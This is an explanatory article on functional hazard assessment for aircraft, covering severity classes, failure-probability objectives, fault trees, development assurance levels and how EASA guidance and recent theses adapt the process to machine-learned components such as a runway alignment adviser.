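# Functional hazard assessment for machine-learned aircraft systems: severity, confidence bounds and explainability

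## What is a functional hazard assessment, and what does severity decide?

A functional hazard assessment (FHA) is the step in aircraft design where engineers list the ways each function can fail and classify each failure's effect by severity. A function is something the aircraft has to do, such as brake on the runway or keep the cabin at a breathable pressure, regardless of which equipment does it. The severity class determines how rare the failure must be and how strictly the developers have to work. Aviation developed this method for hardware with measurable failure rates and software that people write line by line. Neural networks and other programs fitted to data match neither description well, so regulators and researchers are adapting the method to them. Two of the additions are statistical confidence bounds on how often such a program fails and requirements that pilots and engineers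 be able to understand how it reached an output.

### The rule and its two handbooks

For large aeroplanes, the assessment helps show compliance with § 25.1309 of the US federal aviation regulations, which has a harmonised European counterpart. The US Federal Aviation Administration's official guide to the rule is the advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The rule sets requirements for failure conditions, which are states of the aircraft, caused by one or more failures, that affect the aircraft or the people in or near it. A catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single failure. A hazardous one must be extremely remote, and a major one remote.

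Manufacturers can choose how to show all this, and SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes two recommended practices for doing so. ARP4754 covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, from requirements to verification, and ARP4761 covers the safety assessment done alongside it. Aerospace America, an industry magazine, calls them the "what to do" book and the "how to do it" book. Neither is law. SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023) states that other processes may be equally effective, and the FAA accepts the methods when correctly applied but does not require them.

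ARP4761 dates from 1996 and was revised in December 2023 as ARP4761A. Its equivalent from EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation equipment, is ED-135. According to *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure*, a guide from the engineering software vendor Jama Software, the revision splits the
single FHA of 1996 into an aircraft FHA and a system FHA. It also defines a preliminary and a final safety assessment for the whole aircraft, which the 1996 text did not. The revision adds two methods of analysis. In model-based safety analysis, engineers work out combinations of failures from a formal model of the system. Cascading effects analysis follows one failure as it spreads into connected systems. A new appendix covers development assurance levels (DALs), the grades of rigour from E to A that developers work to. The document has grown from 331 pages, according to Aerospace America, to 692,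 according to a catalogue entry for SAE International (2023).

The 2024 circular tells readers to use the latest version of both documents. The FAA's separate circular on ARP4754, *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), predates the current revision B and recognises revision A.

### From the whole aircraft to its parts and back

The FAA draws the process as a V. Engineers assess proposed designs on the left side, working down from the whole aircraft to its parts, and assess the final design on the right side, working up from the parts to the whole aircraft.

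The aircraft FHA comes first. It covers the functions of the aircraft itself, so its failure conditions do not depend on which systems will perform those functions. Engineers use service experience, operational judgement and a top-down examination of each function to produce a list of failure conditions, each with a severity class and a safety objective (the highest average probability allowed for it). The output also includes a DAL for each function. In the preliminary aircraft safety assessment, engineers use that list and a proposed division of functions among the systems to look for failures in several systems that could combine to produce a listed condition. They then set safety requirements for each system, including which systems must stay independent of each other.

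The system FHA repeats the exercise inside each system. Engineers have to examine each function together with related functions elsewhere, because losing two at once can be worse than losing either alone. In the preliminary system safety assessment that follows, they take a proposed architecture and work out how failures of its parts lead to the failure conditions already listed. Engineers divide the safety objectives among the parts at this step, according to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center. The parts receive failure budgets and DALs, and often requirements for a backup or a monitor.

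Once the design is settled, the system safety assessment checks each system as implemented against its requirements. The aircraft safety assessment then combines the results for all the systems. A training company's text on Nordot, a news platform, describes this second assessment as a check that the finished aircraft meets the requirements from the aircraft FHA and the preliminary aircraft safety assessment. The whole process is iterative, and the FAA expects applicants to do the FHA early and update it as the design develops.

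### Five classes and what follows from each

The FAA describes each severity class by its effects on the aircraft, the flight crew and everyone else. The table lists these effects with the safety objectives for large aeroplanes. The circular links the rigour of development to severity but has no table assigning DAL letters, so those in the last column follow the convention of the two SAE books.

| Severity class | Aircraft | Flight crew | Other people | Safety objective, per flight hour | DAL |
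|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | No effect on safety or operational capability | No effect on workload | Inconvenience | None | E |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or capability | Slightly more work | Physical discomfort | Probable: about 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or capability | Discomfort, or significantly more work | Physical distress, possibly injuries | Remote: about 10⁻⁵ | C |
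| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin or capability | So much work or distress that nobody can rely on the crew to do its tasks accurately or completely | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | Extremely remote: about 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Normally the loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacitation | Multiple deaths | Extremely improbable: about 10⁻⁹ | A |

"Multiple" means two or more, so a literal reading allows at most one death in the hazardous class. A condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing is also catastrophic unless other FAA guidance classifies it differently.

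The probabilities are averages. Engineers predict how many times the failure condition will occur over the operating life of every aeroplane of the type, then divide by the total hours those aeroplanes will fly. A probability of 10⁻⁹ means one occurrence in a billion flight hours, which would take a fleet of 1,000 aircraft more than 300 years if each flew 3,000 hours a year. The figures are also approximate, and the FAA will generally accept a calculated value within a factor of two of 10⁻⁵, or within a factor of three of 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁹. For minor conditions the number is only a reference, and applicants need not calculate anything.

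Small aeroplanes have looser values and their own assessment practice, published by the standards body ASTM. According to the summary in iTeh Standards' *Standard Practice for Safety Assessment of Systems and Equipment in Small Aircraft*, the practice takes its FHA methods from ARP4761 and similar documents.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour dates back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. That gave a rate of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all systems together. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft to check this total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that there were no more than one hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, or 10⁻⁹. The FAA has kept the number but warns that meeting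 it is not sufficient if experience indicates that the condition can occur. It also warns that the number was never meant for single failures, which the rule bars from causing a catastrophe however rare they are.

Engineers classify the severity of a failure condition by assuming it has happened and judging its effects, regardless of how often it happens. The FAA calls this classification "necessarily qualitative", though tests or simulation may support it. Probability, by contrast, may be assessed with or without numbers. A statistical bound on a failure rate therefore helps determine whether a design meets its safety objective, but it doesn't make it more certain that "hazardous" was the right class.

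### One row of an assessment

One function an FHA might cover is keeping the cabin at a breathable pressure. At cruising altitude the air outside is too thin to keep people conscious for long, so the aircraft pumps air in, and an outflow valve controls how much escapes. A separate warning sounds if the pressure falls too far. The FHA row for this function might read as follows.

| Entry | Content |
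|---|---|
| Function | Keep the cabin at a breathable pressure |
| Failure condition | The cabin loses pressure and the crew gets no warning |
| Flight phase | Cruise |
| Effect on the aircraft | Nobody is able to fly it |
| Effect on the flight crew | Incapacitation from lack of oxygen |
| Effect on other people | Multiple deaths |
| Severity class | Catastrophic |
| Safety objective | About 10⁻⁹ per flight hour |
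| DAL of the function | A |

The neighbouring rows would be less severe, because each involves only one of the two failures that together kill people. If the pressure is lost but the warning works, the pilots put on oxygen masks and descend, so the loss of pressure falls into a lower class. If the warning fails while the pressure holds, nothing happens on that flight. The FAA still wants the loss of such a warning classed as major unless the applicant can show otherwise, because it leaves the crew less able to cope if the pressure is lost later.

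A loss of pressure with a warning is put in a milder class because the pilots are expected to respond correctly. The FAA lets applicants assume this, but they must verify that the indication appears, that the crew will recognise it, and that the crew can reasonably be expected to complete the action in time. They must also consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all. Applicants do not estimate the probability of pilot error, because the FAA does not currently consider such estimates feasible. Instead, engineers, pilots and human-factors specialists judge whether the crew action is achievable.

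### Dividing the safety objective

A fault tree starts from one failure condition and works down to the failures that could cause it. Where all the causes below a point have to be present together, an AND gate joins them, and engineers multiply the probabilities, provided that the causes are independent. Where any one cause is enough, they use an OR gate and, for small probabilities, add. For the cabin, a tree with illustrative budgets might look like this:

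```
Cabin loses pressure, no warning            10⁻⁹ per flight hour
└── AND
    ├── Cabin loses pressure                10⁻⁶ per flight hour
    │   └── OR
    │       ├── Outflow valve fails open    5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour
    │       └── Air supply fails            5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour
    └── Warning has already failed,
        and nobody has noticed              10⁻³
```

The branch for the warning has no "per flight hour" because the failure is hidden. A silent alarm looks the same whether it is working or not, so the branch uses the probability that the alarm has already failed when pressure is lost. If the alarm fails at a rate of λ per hour and mechanics check it every T hours, that probability is at most about λT. With a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and a check every 1,000 hours, λT is 10⁻³.

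The FAA uses the same figures, 10⁻⁶ and 1/1000, to show that the more likely one failure is, the less likely the other must be. If the cabin lost pressure at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, the probability of the hidden failure could be at most 10⁻⁴, and mechanics would need to check the alarm every 100 hours. A severity class can therefore determine a maintenance schedule, although the FAA wants designers to look first for practical automatic monitoring that would reveal the failure at once.

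The FAA limits the trade when one hidden failure and one further failure are enough to cause a catastrophe. It caps the probability of the hidden failure at 1/1000 and that of the further failure at about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, whatever their product. In its worked example, one pair has a product of 10⁻⁹ but does not comply because the hidden failure has a probability of 4 × 10⁻³.

Independence matters more than any of these budgets, because the multiplication at the top of the tree is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose that the valve controller and the warning read the same pressure sensor, and the sensor sticks at a normal value. The controller lets air escape and the warning doesn't sound. The FAA treats any set of failures that an applicant cannot show to be independent as a single failure, so this design breaks the rule even if the sensor almost never sticks. Engineers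 run a separate common mode analysis to look for shared causes, including mistakes in specification, manufacture and maintenance.

The numbers at the bottom of the tree are also estimates. The FAA says that data on component failure rates are typically not precise enough to give accurate probabilities, and it asks applicants to allow for the uncertainty conservatively. It does not prescribe a confidence level for these estimates.

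### Why conventional software has a level and no failure rate

The valve controller contains a program that could have a mistake in it. The tree above includes no probability for such a mistake, and under current practice it would not. Pai points out that in conventional systems, engineers divide, allocate and verify numerical safety objectives only for hardware, and that the standards for airborne software deliberately avoid the idea of a failure probability.

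The reason is that hardware and software fail differently. A valve wears, corrodes or cracks. Each copy fails at a different time, so engineers can observe a failure rate over thousands of copies. A program does not wear out. If it mishandles some combination of inputs, every copy has that error from the first day and will fail whenever the combination occurs. A second computer running the same program therefore gives no protection against the error. The fault is in the design, and it arose when somebody wrote a wrong requirement or wrote code that did not match a correct one.

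The FAA considers exhaustive testing appropriate for simple systems. For complex or highly integrated systems, it may be impossible because nobody can determine all the states the system can be in, or impractical because it would take too many tests. Developers instead follow a disciplined process that aims to prevent errors and catch any that remain. They write down the requirements, validate that they are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. DO-178 is the recognised standard for software. The DAL determines how much of this work developers do, and it is most demanding for software whose malfunction could be catastrophic.

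Severity therefore sets both a probability requirement for hardware and a level of rigour for development. The two share a row in the table but are not interchangeable. Level A is a judgement that the developers have done enough to find and correct errors, not a measured failure probability of 10⁻⁹.

### Learned models in plain words

A learned model is a function from inputs to outputs that an algorithm has fitted to examples. Pai works with an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground, in which a forward-facing camera films the route and a neural network detects the No Entry signs that mark restricted areas. The input is an image and the output is a detection or a non-detection. The algorithm fits the model to training data, which in this case are images paired with the right answers. Developers hold back further examples, called test data, to check how the model performs on images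 that were not used in the fitting. A model generalises if it gives the right answers on such unseen inputs, though it usually gets some wrong.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated range of conditions in which the model is meant to work. For the sign detector, it might cover lighting, weather, types of airport, and how far away a sign can be. Pai adds that a careful description of the ODD must include how often different inputs occur.

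A learned component is the model together with the hardware and software that run it and process its data. In Pai's example, the component collects the network's outputs for twelve images and confirms a sign only if enough of them contain a detection, so it can still confirm a sign that the network misses in one image.

A model that stops learning before it enters service resembles conventional software in one respect: the same input always produces the same output, right or wrong. Its errors are systematic. It can nevertheless have a failure probability, which comes from the inputs. Pai defines it as

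$$\Pr(f(x) \neq y) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

where *f* is the model, *y* is the right answer for input *x*, Pr(*x*) is the probability of meeting that input in service, and **1**<sub>*f*</sub>(*x*) is 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. In words, it is the share of inputs, weighted by how often they turn up, on which the model errs. Move the aircraft to airports with differently lit signs and the probability changes, though the model has not.

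One could write the same formula for a conventional program. The software standards omit it, which is acceptable because developers can trace the program back to requirements that people wrote and checked. A neural network's mapping comes from data, and developers expect some wrong answers even when they have made no mistakes, so its failure rate is harder to leave out. In Pai's example, failure to alert the crew near a restricted area is a minor failure condition, since the pilots are still looking out of the window, and its safety objective is 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree assigns 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs the learned component misses. Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ to allow for an average of two signs on a four-hour flight. He expects authorities to require a safety objective of this kind for learned components, as well as a DAL.

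## How has the process been changed for learned components, and by whom?

Conventional assessment gives hardware a failure budget and software only a DAL. A trained model fits neither category. It does not fail at random as a valve does, but it is wrong on some inputs even when nobody has made a mistake that a reviewer could find and correct.

Learned models are also hard to trace to requirements. Under DO-178C, the current edition of the software standard, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to the requirement. This helps them show that the program does what they asked for and nothing else. In *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (2026), a master's thesis written with Leonardo's helicopter division, Dalla Corte describes a neural network as a large number of unstructured intermediate computations, often millions. An engineer can trace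 the requirement "detect the sign" to the network as a whole, but not to any particular number inside it.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) notes that the behaviour of a learned system may be difficult to describe fully by breaking requirements down level by level, and that its performance depends heavily on data. It made these points in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a September 2026 conference of civil aviation authorities. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a journal article, attributes the shortcomings of DO-178 to the same shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development.

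Parts of DO-178C remain useful for learned components. Dalla Corte cites two studies, one at level C and one at level D, in which Dmitriev and colleagues went through the standard's objectives for systems built on neural networks. Where an objective had no counterpart for a network, they proposed something new. Dalla Corte expects the objectives on testing, traceability and explainability to be the hardest to carry over.

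### What EASA kept and what it added

EASA set out its approach in *Concept Paper: Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, whose second issue dates from March 2024. The agency keeps the existing principles of safety assessment and adds guidance specific to AI. The paper lists objectives in anticipation of future rules, and the agency warns that it is not yet definitive or detailed guidance. Where practicable, an objective comes with "anticipated means of compliance", which are ways an applicant could meet it.

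The levels in the title describe how much authority the system has. At Level 1 it informs or advises, and a person makes every decision and takes every action. At Level 2 it can select and carry out actions itself, while a person oversees it and can override it at any time. Level 3, which Issue 2 does not cover, gives the system full authority. These levels are separate from DALs. A system that only gives advice is at Level 1, but if following bad advice could destroy the aircraft, the severity of that failure would still call for DAL A.

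Issue 2 also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and models that keep learning in service. Developers have to freeze a model before EASA approves it.

In the paper, EASA adds a layer between the system and its individual hardware and software items. It calls this layer the AI/ML constituent, which is the learned component defined earlier. Everything outside this layer follows existing guidance. Inside it, EASA adds "learning assurance", which has the same purpose as development assurance but addresses errors in the data and the training. Developers have to show that the model performs as required, generalises to inputs it has not seen, and is robust.

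Engineers draw learning assurance as a W, rather than the V of conventional development. In Dalla Corte's account, developers collect separate data sets for training, for choosing between candidate models and for testing. They choose a type of model, set performance targets, train the model and verify it. This verification is the middle peak of the W. They then move the model to the aircraft's own computer, which usually means simplifying it, for instance by removing connections or storing its numbers less precisely. They therefore verify it again, and finish by checking that they used the data correctly throughout.

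Safety engineers decide how well the model has to perform. The people doing learning assurance estimate how much worse it will do on new data, and the safety engineers use that estimate in their assessment.

### The nine means of compliance

EASA's main safety objective, SA-01, is for applicants to carry out a safety assessment for all AI-based systems and subsystems, and to identify and address whatever machine learning introduces. Dalla Corte reproduces the nine means of compliance given for SA-01 in Issue 2.

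Under SA-01-1, applicants assign the DAL with the existing standards, starting from the severity of the failure and working down to the learned component. In a conventional system, developers may give a part a lower level if the design ensures that no single failure or development error can lead directly to the failure condition, for example because an independent monitor would catch it. EASA does not allow this reduction for any item inside a learned component. A learned part behind an independent monitor in a level C function therefore stays at level C, whereas a conventional part might qualify for level D. EASA will revisit this restriction once it has more experience.

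Under SA-01-2, developers choose metrics, which measure how well the component performs. They use many metrics while training a model, but at least some of those chosen here have to be informative about reliability. A model's output usually only approximates the right answer, and the acceptable error depends on the application. Dalla Corte prefers to count how often the error exceeds a safety threshold, because a model with a very low average error can still be dangerously wrong in a few situations.

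SA-01-3 deals with inputs from outside the conditions the designers planned for. EASA distinguishes the ODD of the learned component from the operational domain of the whole system, and asks for a different response in each case. If an input is outside the ODD, the component should still deliver its intended behaviour, and Dalla Corte suggests falling back on a conventional equivalent. If conditions are outside the operational domain, the system cannot do its job, so it has to alert the crew, who follow a procedure to stay safe.

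Either response depends on detecting the problem. For a handful of sensor readings, a conventional program can check that each value is within its range. An image has too many values for that, and a foggy picture may contain no pixel that is unusual on its own. EASA suggests a discriminator, a second model trained to judge whether an input resembles those the first model was designed for. Dalla Corte sees a trade-off between the two methods. Range checks rely on an expert to name every parameter that matters, and the expert may miss one. A discriminator avoids this but adds another learned model that also needs assurance.

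SA-01-4 and SA-01-5 concern uncertainty. Applicants list every source of it and classify each as epistemic or aleatory. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as training data that does not cover the whole ODD. Developers can reduce it with better data and a better model, so EASA assigns it to learning assurance. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise. It cannot be eliminated, so safety engineers have to minimise it as far as practical and assess its effects on the system.

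SA-01-6 calls for a list of the ways the component can fail and the means of detecting each one. Engineers have long applied the idea of a failure mode to valves and sensors, and this extends it to a model, which can fail without anything breaking.

SA-01-7 departs most from conventional practice. When the safety assessment needs numbers, the metrics should provide a conservative estimate of the probability of each failure mode. A learned component, unlike conventional software, may therefore need a failure probability as well as a DAL, and engineers can put that probability into the fault tree.

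SA-01-8 adds a margin to that estimate because developers can measure the error only on data they have, and the model will receive new data in service. EASA proposes adding the generalisation gap to the measured error and using the sum as the estimate for service. If a model errs on 2% of known inputs and the developers can show that the gap is at most one percentage point, the safety assessment should assume 3%. EASA cautions that these errors are averages. A model that errs on 3% of all inputs may err on far more of those it receives at dusk.

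The margin applies to how often the component fails and leaves the severity class as it was.

Under SA-01-9, EASA asks applicants to verify that the finished component meets these requirements, including any for independence. Designers of conventional systems often improve reliability by duplicating a function, but two learned models may fail on the same inputs. Suppose two networks each miss one sign in a hundred. If their errors are independent, both miss the same sign once in 10,000. If they were trained on similar pictures and both tend to miss signs with faded paint, they could both miss the same sign close to once in a hundred. EASA therefore wants applicants to check that the errors are uncorrelated.

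EASA also suggests an order of work for deriving the requirements, which includes two steps beyond the nine means of compliance. One is to work out how conventional processing after the model changes the probability of failure. Pai's sign detector, for example, combines the network's outputs over several images. A designer can therefore use such processing to lower the component's failure probability, but not its DAL, because of the ban on reduction. The other step is to closely examine the cases with the largest errors and find a way to mitigate them.

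All of this is part of the initial safety assessment, which applicants complete during design. EASA also asks for a continuous safety assessment in service, to check that the guarantees from the design phase still hold.

### A modified process, stage by stage

EASA's objectives do not specify who must add what to which document. Dalla Corte specifies this for regression models, which output a quantity such as a distance or an angle. He builds on Claudia Ranieri's 2023 thesis, also written with Leonardo, on models that sort inputs into categories. He limits his process mainly to components whose failure would be major at worst. The following table shows what changes.

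| Stage | Change for a learned component |
|---|---|
| Aircraft FHA | None |
| Preliminary aircraft safety assessment | None |
| System FHA | A new column headed "Function provided by AI/ML constituent?". For each "YES", engineers also examine the component's failure modes and how to detect them |
| Preliminary system safety assessment | New requirements for the model's performance, for detecting inputs outside the ODD and for handling uncertainty, alongside DALs, hardware failure rates and independence |
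| System safety assessment | Evidence that the component meets the new requirements, and that the model still behaves as intended once installed in its operating environment |
| Aircraft safety assessment | None |

The aircraft-level stages can stay the same because an aircraft FHA does not depend on which equipment performs each function. Engineers may not know at that point whether a function will involve a learned model. Wrong guidance towards a runway also has the same effect on the aircraft whether it comes from a neural network or a mistake in a conventional program.

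If the new column in the system FHA is marked "NO", engineers carry on as before. If it is marked "YES", they also follow the AI-specific process. Dalla Corte allows for an optional second table at a lower level of the design, where engineers can record details such as whether a failure comes from hardware or software, or whether its severity depends on how long it lasts.

He identifies two failure modes for a regression model:

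- **Loss of function:** the model does not respond.
- **Misleading function:** the model returns a value unacceptably far from the right one.

A frozen output, where the model keeps returning the same value, is a special case of misleading output. Dalla Corte suggests analysing it separately because it has different triggers and engineers would detect it differently. Inputs from outside the operational design domain (ODD) also contribute to misleading outputs.

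The safety engineers define "unacceptably far" by setting a numerical tolerance for each application. Dalla Corte takes it from regulations where there are any, and otherwise from the tolerances of an equivalent conventional system. If neither exists, the applicant proposes a value based on engineering judgement and agrees it with the authority. The tolerance determines what counts as a failure, so a looser one would make the same model look safer.

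The preliminary system safety assessment gains the most. In it, engineers turn each "YES" into requirements that a model developer can work to before any aircraft hardware is available for testing. Dalla Corte sees this as an advantage for companies that buy models from suppliers, since they can specify the performance in advance. The component's hardware must still meet the usual failure-rate limits. He notes that current graphics processors would not meet the DAL requirements, and he considers chips whose logic developers can configure more promising.

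### One row for a runway adviser

Dalla Corte applies the process to a hypothetical Runway Alignment System, which helps pilots of large helicopters line up with a runway during descent and approach, in daylight and good visibility. A separate system detects the runway in the pilots' field of view and switches the Runway Alignment System on.

The learned model predicts how far the helicopter's latitude and longitude will change over the next ten seconds. Its input is the last twelve seconds of flight, sampled five times a second. Each sample has ten values, including position, speed, height, direction and distance to the runway. Conventional software turns the prediction into a correction towards the runway's centreline and shows it on a display. The system has no control over the aircraft, which makes it Level 1 in EASA's scheme.

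All the inputs are named quantities, so the ODD is a list of ranges. For example, the helicopter has to be between 50 and 3,000 feet above the ground, with a ground speed of 120 to 160 knots and a track within 15 degrees of the runway's direction. A conventional program checks each value and switches the advice off if any is outside its range.

The system FHA classes loss of this function's guidance as minor, whether or not the crew gets an indication of it, and misleading guidance as major. The monitor that checks the inputs can also fail, either by blocking good inputs, which amounts to a loss of guidance, or by letting bad ones through, which amounts to misleading guidance. The thesis classes one of these monitor failures as major and the other as minor.

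The following row for misleading guidance combines the system FHA with the requirements that Dalla Corte derives from it in the next stage.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | FF 00.05.4.5 |
| Function | Help the pilots line up with the runway |
| Failure condition | The guidance is misleading, although the monitor accepted the input as inside the ODD |
| Flight phase | Descent and approach |
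| Effects | Those of the major class, such as a significant loss of safety margin or significantly more work for the crew |
| Severity class | Major |
| Function provided by AI/ML constituent? | YES |
| Related failure at aircraft level | Erroneous guidance from the Runway Alignment System |
| DAL | C |
| Requirement for random hardware failures | Below 10⁻⁵ per flight hour |
| Requirement for the model | A limit on how often its error exceeds the tolerance |

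The design probably helps keep this failure out of the hazardous class, because the pilots can see the runway, are supposed to cross-check the advice against the flight management system, and make any correction themselves. A system that sent the same prediction straight to the flight controls would need a new classification.

The last two entries are not comparable because they use different units. The hardware requirement is a probability per flight hour, as in any conventional assessment. The model requirement is a share of the model's outputs, set at 5% less a margin for the generalisation gap. Dalla Corte describes his limit as one constraint on the component, to be combined with monitors, fallbacks and human oversight. Pai goes further by giving the learned component its own budget in the fault tree, in the same units as the rest of the tree.

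The example shows how to write the requirements but not whether a network could meet them, because Dalla Corte gives no measured error rate for the network he specifies. That network has two recurrent layers of 64 cells, which process the samples in sequence, followed by a layer of 64 neurons and two outputs.

### The uncertainty table

The other new document in the thesis is the table of uncertainties, which addresses SA-01-4 and SA-01-5. For each uncertainty, engineers record the component affected, the source, a short description, the type and, if it is aleatory, the mitigation. The main entries for the runway adviser are as follows.

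| Source | How it affects the model | Type | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | The sensors add noise to the inputs | Aleatory | Filters and mathematical models of the noise |
| Wind | The training data did not include wind explicitly | Aleatory | Add wind to the inputs |
| Inaccurate labels | Some "right answers" in the data are slightly wrong | Aleatory | A group of experts does the labelling |
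| Errors in the runway database | The model receives a wrong runway position or direction | Aleatory | A certified database with regular updates |
| Errors that come in runs | One wrong output makes the next more likely to be wrong | Aleatory | Analyse the correlation |
| Poor training data | The data is incomplete or unrepresentative | Epistemic | Left to learning assurance |
| Unsuitable or unstable model | The model is too simple or too complex, or lacks stability | Epistemic | Left to learning assurance |

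The type of uncertainty determines who deals with it. Wind is debatable because Dalla Corte calls it aleatory, but his remedy is to give the model information it lacked, and EASA defines a lack of information as epistemic. On that reading, wind would belong to learning assurance, and the safety engineers would have no mitigation to record. Two applicants could follow the same guidance and divide the work differently, so it would help if a safety engineer checked that every entry in the table is assigned to someone.

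In the thesis, Dalla Corte lets each applicant choose the uncertainty threshold beyond which the system rejects an output, rather than setting a general numerical limit. The suitable limit depends on how the applicant estimates the model's uncertainty about a single output, and there are many ways to do this. One is to train several models from different starting points and see how far they disagree. Another is to calculate an interval that should contain the true value with a stated probability.

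### What the authorities and standards bodies have issued

EASA has not yet issued binding rules specifically for learned components. Applicants must still comply with the ordinary certification rules, and Issue 2 of the concept paper offers guidance on how a learned component might do so. The guidance can still affect a certification project, because EASA may refer to it in a certification review item, a document specific to that project.

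EASA took the first step towards binding requirements on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025), a trade-press report, describes it as the agency's first regulatory proposal on AI for aviation, with a three-month consultation period. The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems across many industries. EASA aims to translate these into detailed specifications for aviation. The specifications are generic, and Unmanned Airspace, a news site, reported that the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to the rules for each area of aviation. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA still presented the notice as a proposal.

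EASA has also drafted a new version of the concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, which it released on 3 June 2026 for comment until 12 August. According to the announcement (EASA, 2026), the draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules and knowledge) and Level 3 systems, including operations where no person is present. EASA still called it "proposed" in September. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, places both the rulemaking and the new issue in a phase that runs from 2024 to 2027.

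Industry is writing its own standard through a joint committee of SAE International (G-34) and EUROCAE (WG-114). In 2021 the committee published AIR6988/ER-022, a statement of concerns about how existing standards fall short for machine learning. It then began work on ARP6983/ED-324, a process standard meant to give developers of learned components an agreed way of working, as DO-178C does for software. In March 2024 EASA described this standard as still in progress and expected to draw on it for its own means of compliance. Dalla Corte, surveying the guidance available in March 2026, relied on EASA's concept paper and the conventional standards and did not list ARP6983.

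The FAA has been less specific than EASA. Its project with Daedalean, a company developing neural networks for aircraft, ended with a 2021 report on landing guidance for small aeroplanes. According to Dalla Corte, the project aimed to try out the W-shaped process in practice and inform policy. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles and planned work but has no equivalent of EASA's list of objectives. Applicants for large aeroplanes still start from § 25.1309.

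### How severe may the failure of a learned component be?

Dalla Corte writes that the concept paper does not currently allow AI systems whose failure would have hazardous or catastrophic effects. Issue 2 of the paper sets a similar limit, but bases it on development assurance levels (DALs). EASA states that it will initially accept only applications in which the learned component contains no items at level A or B. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled training data, it will accept only level D.

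The two versions usually have the same result for the learned component itself, because hazardous failures require level B, catastrophic failures require level A, and the ban on reduction rules out any lower level.

EASA's guidance explicitly covers systems that contribute to catastrophic and hazardous failure conditions. Such a system can have conventional parts at level A and a learned component at level C, provided that the learned component's own failures are no worse than major. For example, an aircraft's navigation system might include a learned component that gives advice the pilots could safely ignore. EASA's guidance would cover that system, but Dalla Corte's wording would seem to exclude it.

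EASA gives two reasons for the limit. It has little experience of applying the guidance to supervised learning, and some of the more demanding objectives do not yet have means of compliance suitable for the highest levels. EASA also lists the generalisation bound among the methods that are still immature for unsupervised learning.

The limit also makes the numerical requirements less demanding. A major failure condition has a safety objective of about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, so for now nobody has to show EASA that a learned component would cause a catastrophe less than once in a billion flight hours. Dalla Corte suggests performance limits for hazardous and catastrophic failures anyway, but notes that those classes may need further investigation.

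The June 2026 draft would extend the guidance to systems with far more authority, but a system's authority is distinct from the severity of its failures. EASA's announcement does not mention any change to the limit on DALs. Under Issue 2, which is still the latest final version, a learned component can go no higher than level C.

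## What could a confidence bound on a severity class mean?

A confidence bound is a limit on a number estimated from data, but engineers choose a severity class by judgement, not from a sample. The class is one of five ranked names, so "major" and "catastrophic", for example, can't be averaged.

A request for a confidence bound on severity could therefore mean several things. The person asking may doubt that the engineers chose the right class. They may want a bound on how often the failure happens, because the class determines how often it is allowed to happen. Or they may want to know how far to trust the whole safety argument, and expect more certainty where more people could die.

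### When engineers doubt the class

Take a hypothetical learned component that guides pilots towards a runway. The engineers are 90% sure that misleading guidance is a major failure condition, because the pilots would notice the error and correct it. They give the other 10% to the possibility that the pilots would follow the guidance into the ground, which would be catastrophic. They enter "major" in the assessment, and the finished design just meets the major objective of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The expected rate of catastrophic failures is then

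$$0.1 \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-6} \text{ per flight hour},$$

which is a thousand times the catastrophic objective of 10⁻⁹. A small doubt has this large an effect because the catastrophic objective is 10,000 times stricter than the major one, while the engineers consider the catastrophic class only nine times less likely.

The 10% could describe two situations. The engineers may not know whether pilots can detect the error at all. In that case the true catastrophic rate is either zero or 10⁻⁵, and 10⁻⁶ is only a weighted average of the two. Or they may know that one approach in ten takes place in cloud, where the pilots can't see the runway. Then 10⁻⁶ is the rate the fleet would experience, and there is no real doubt about the class. The engineers should split the row into one for clear air and one for cloud, and class each.

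If the doubt is real, the engineers could deal with it in at least three ways.

| Rule | Failure rate allowed, per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|
| Take the worst class | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Weight the classes by probability | 10⁻⁸ | Undefined |
| Gather evidence until the doubt closes | 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹, depending on the evidence | C or A |

Taking the worst class is simple and conservative, but it would rule out a learned component under EASA's current guidance, which accepts nothing above level C. It also requires a limit on which outcomes count as credible, because almost any failure could lead to a crash in some imaginable scenario.

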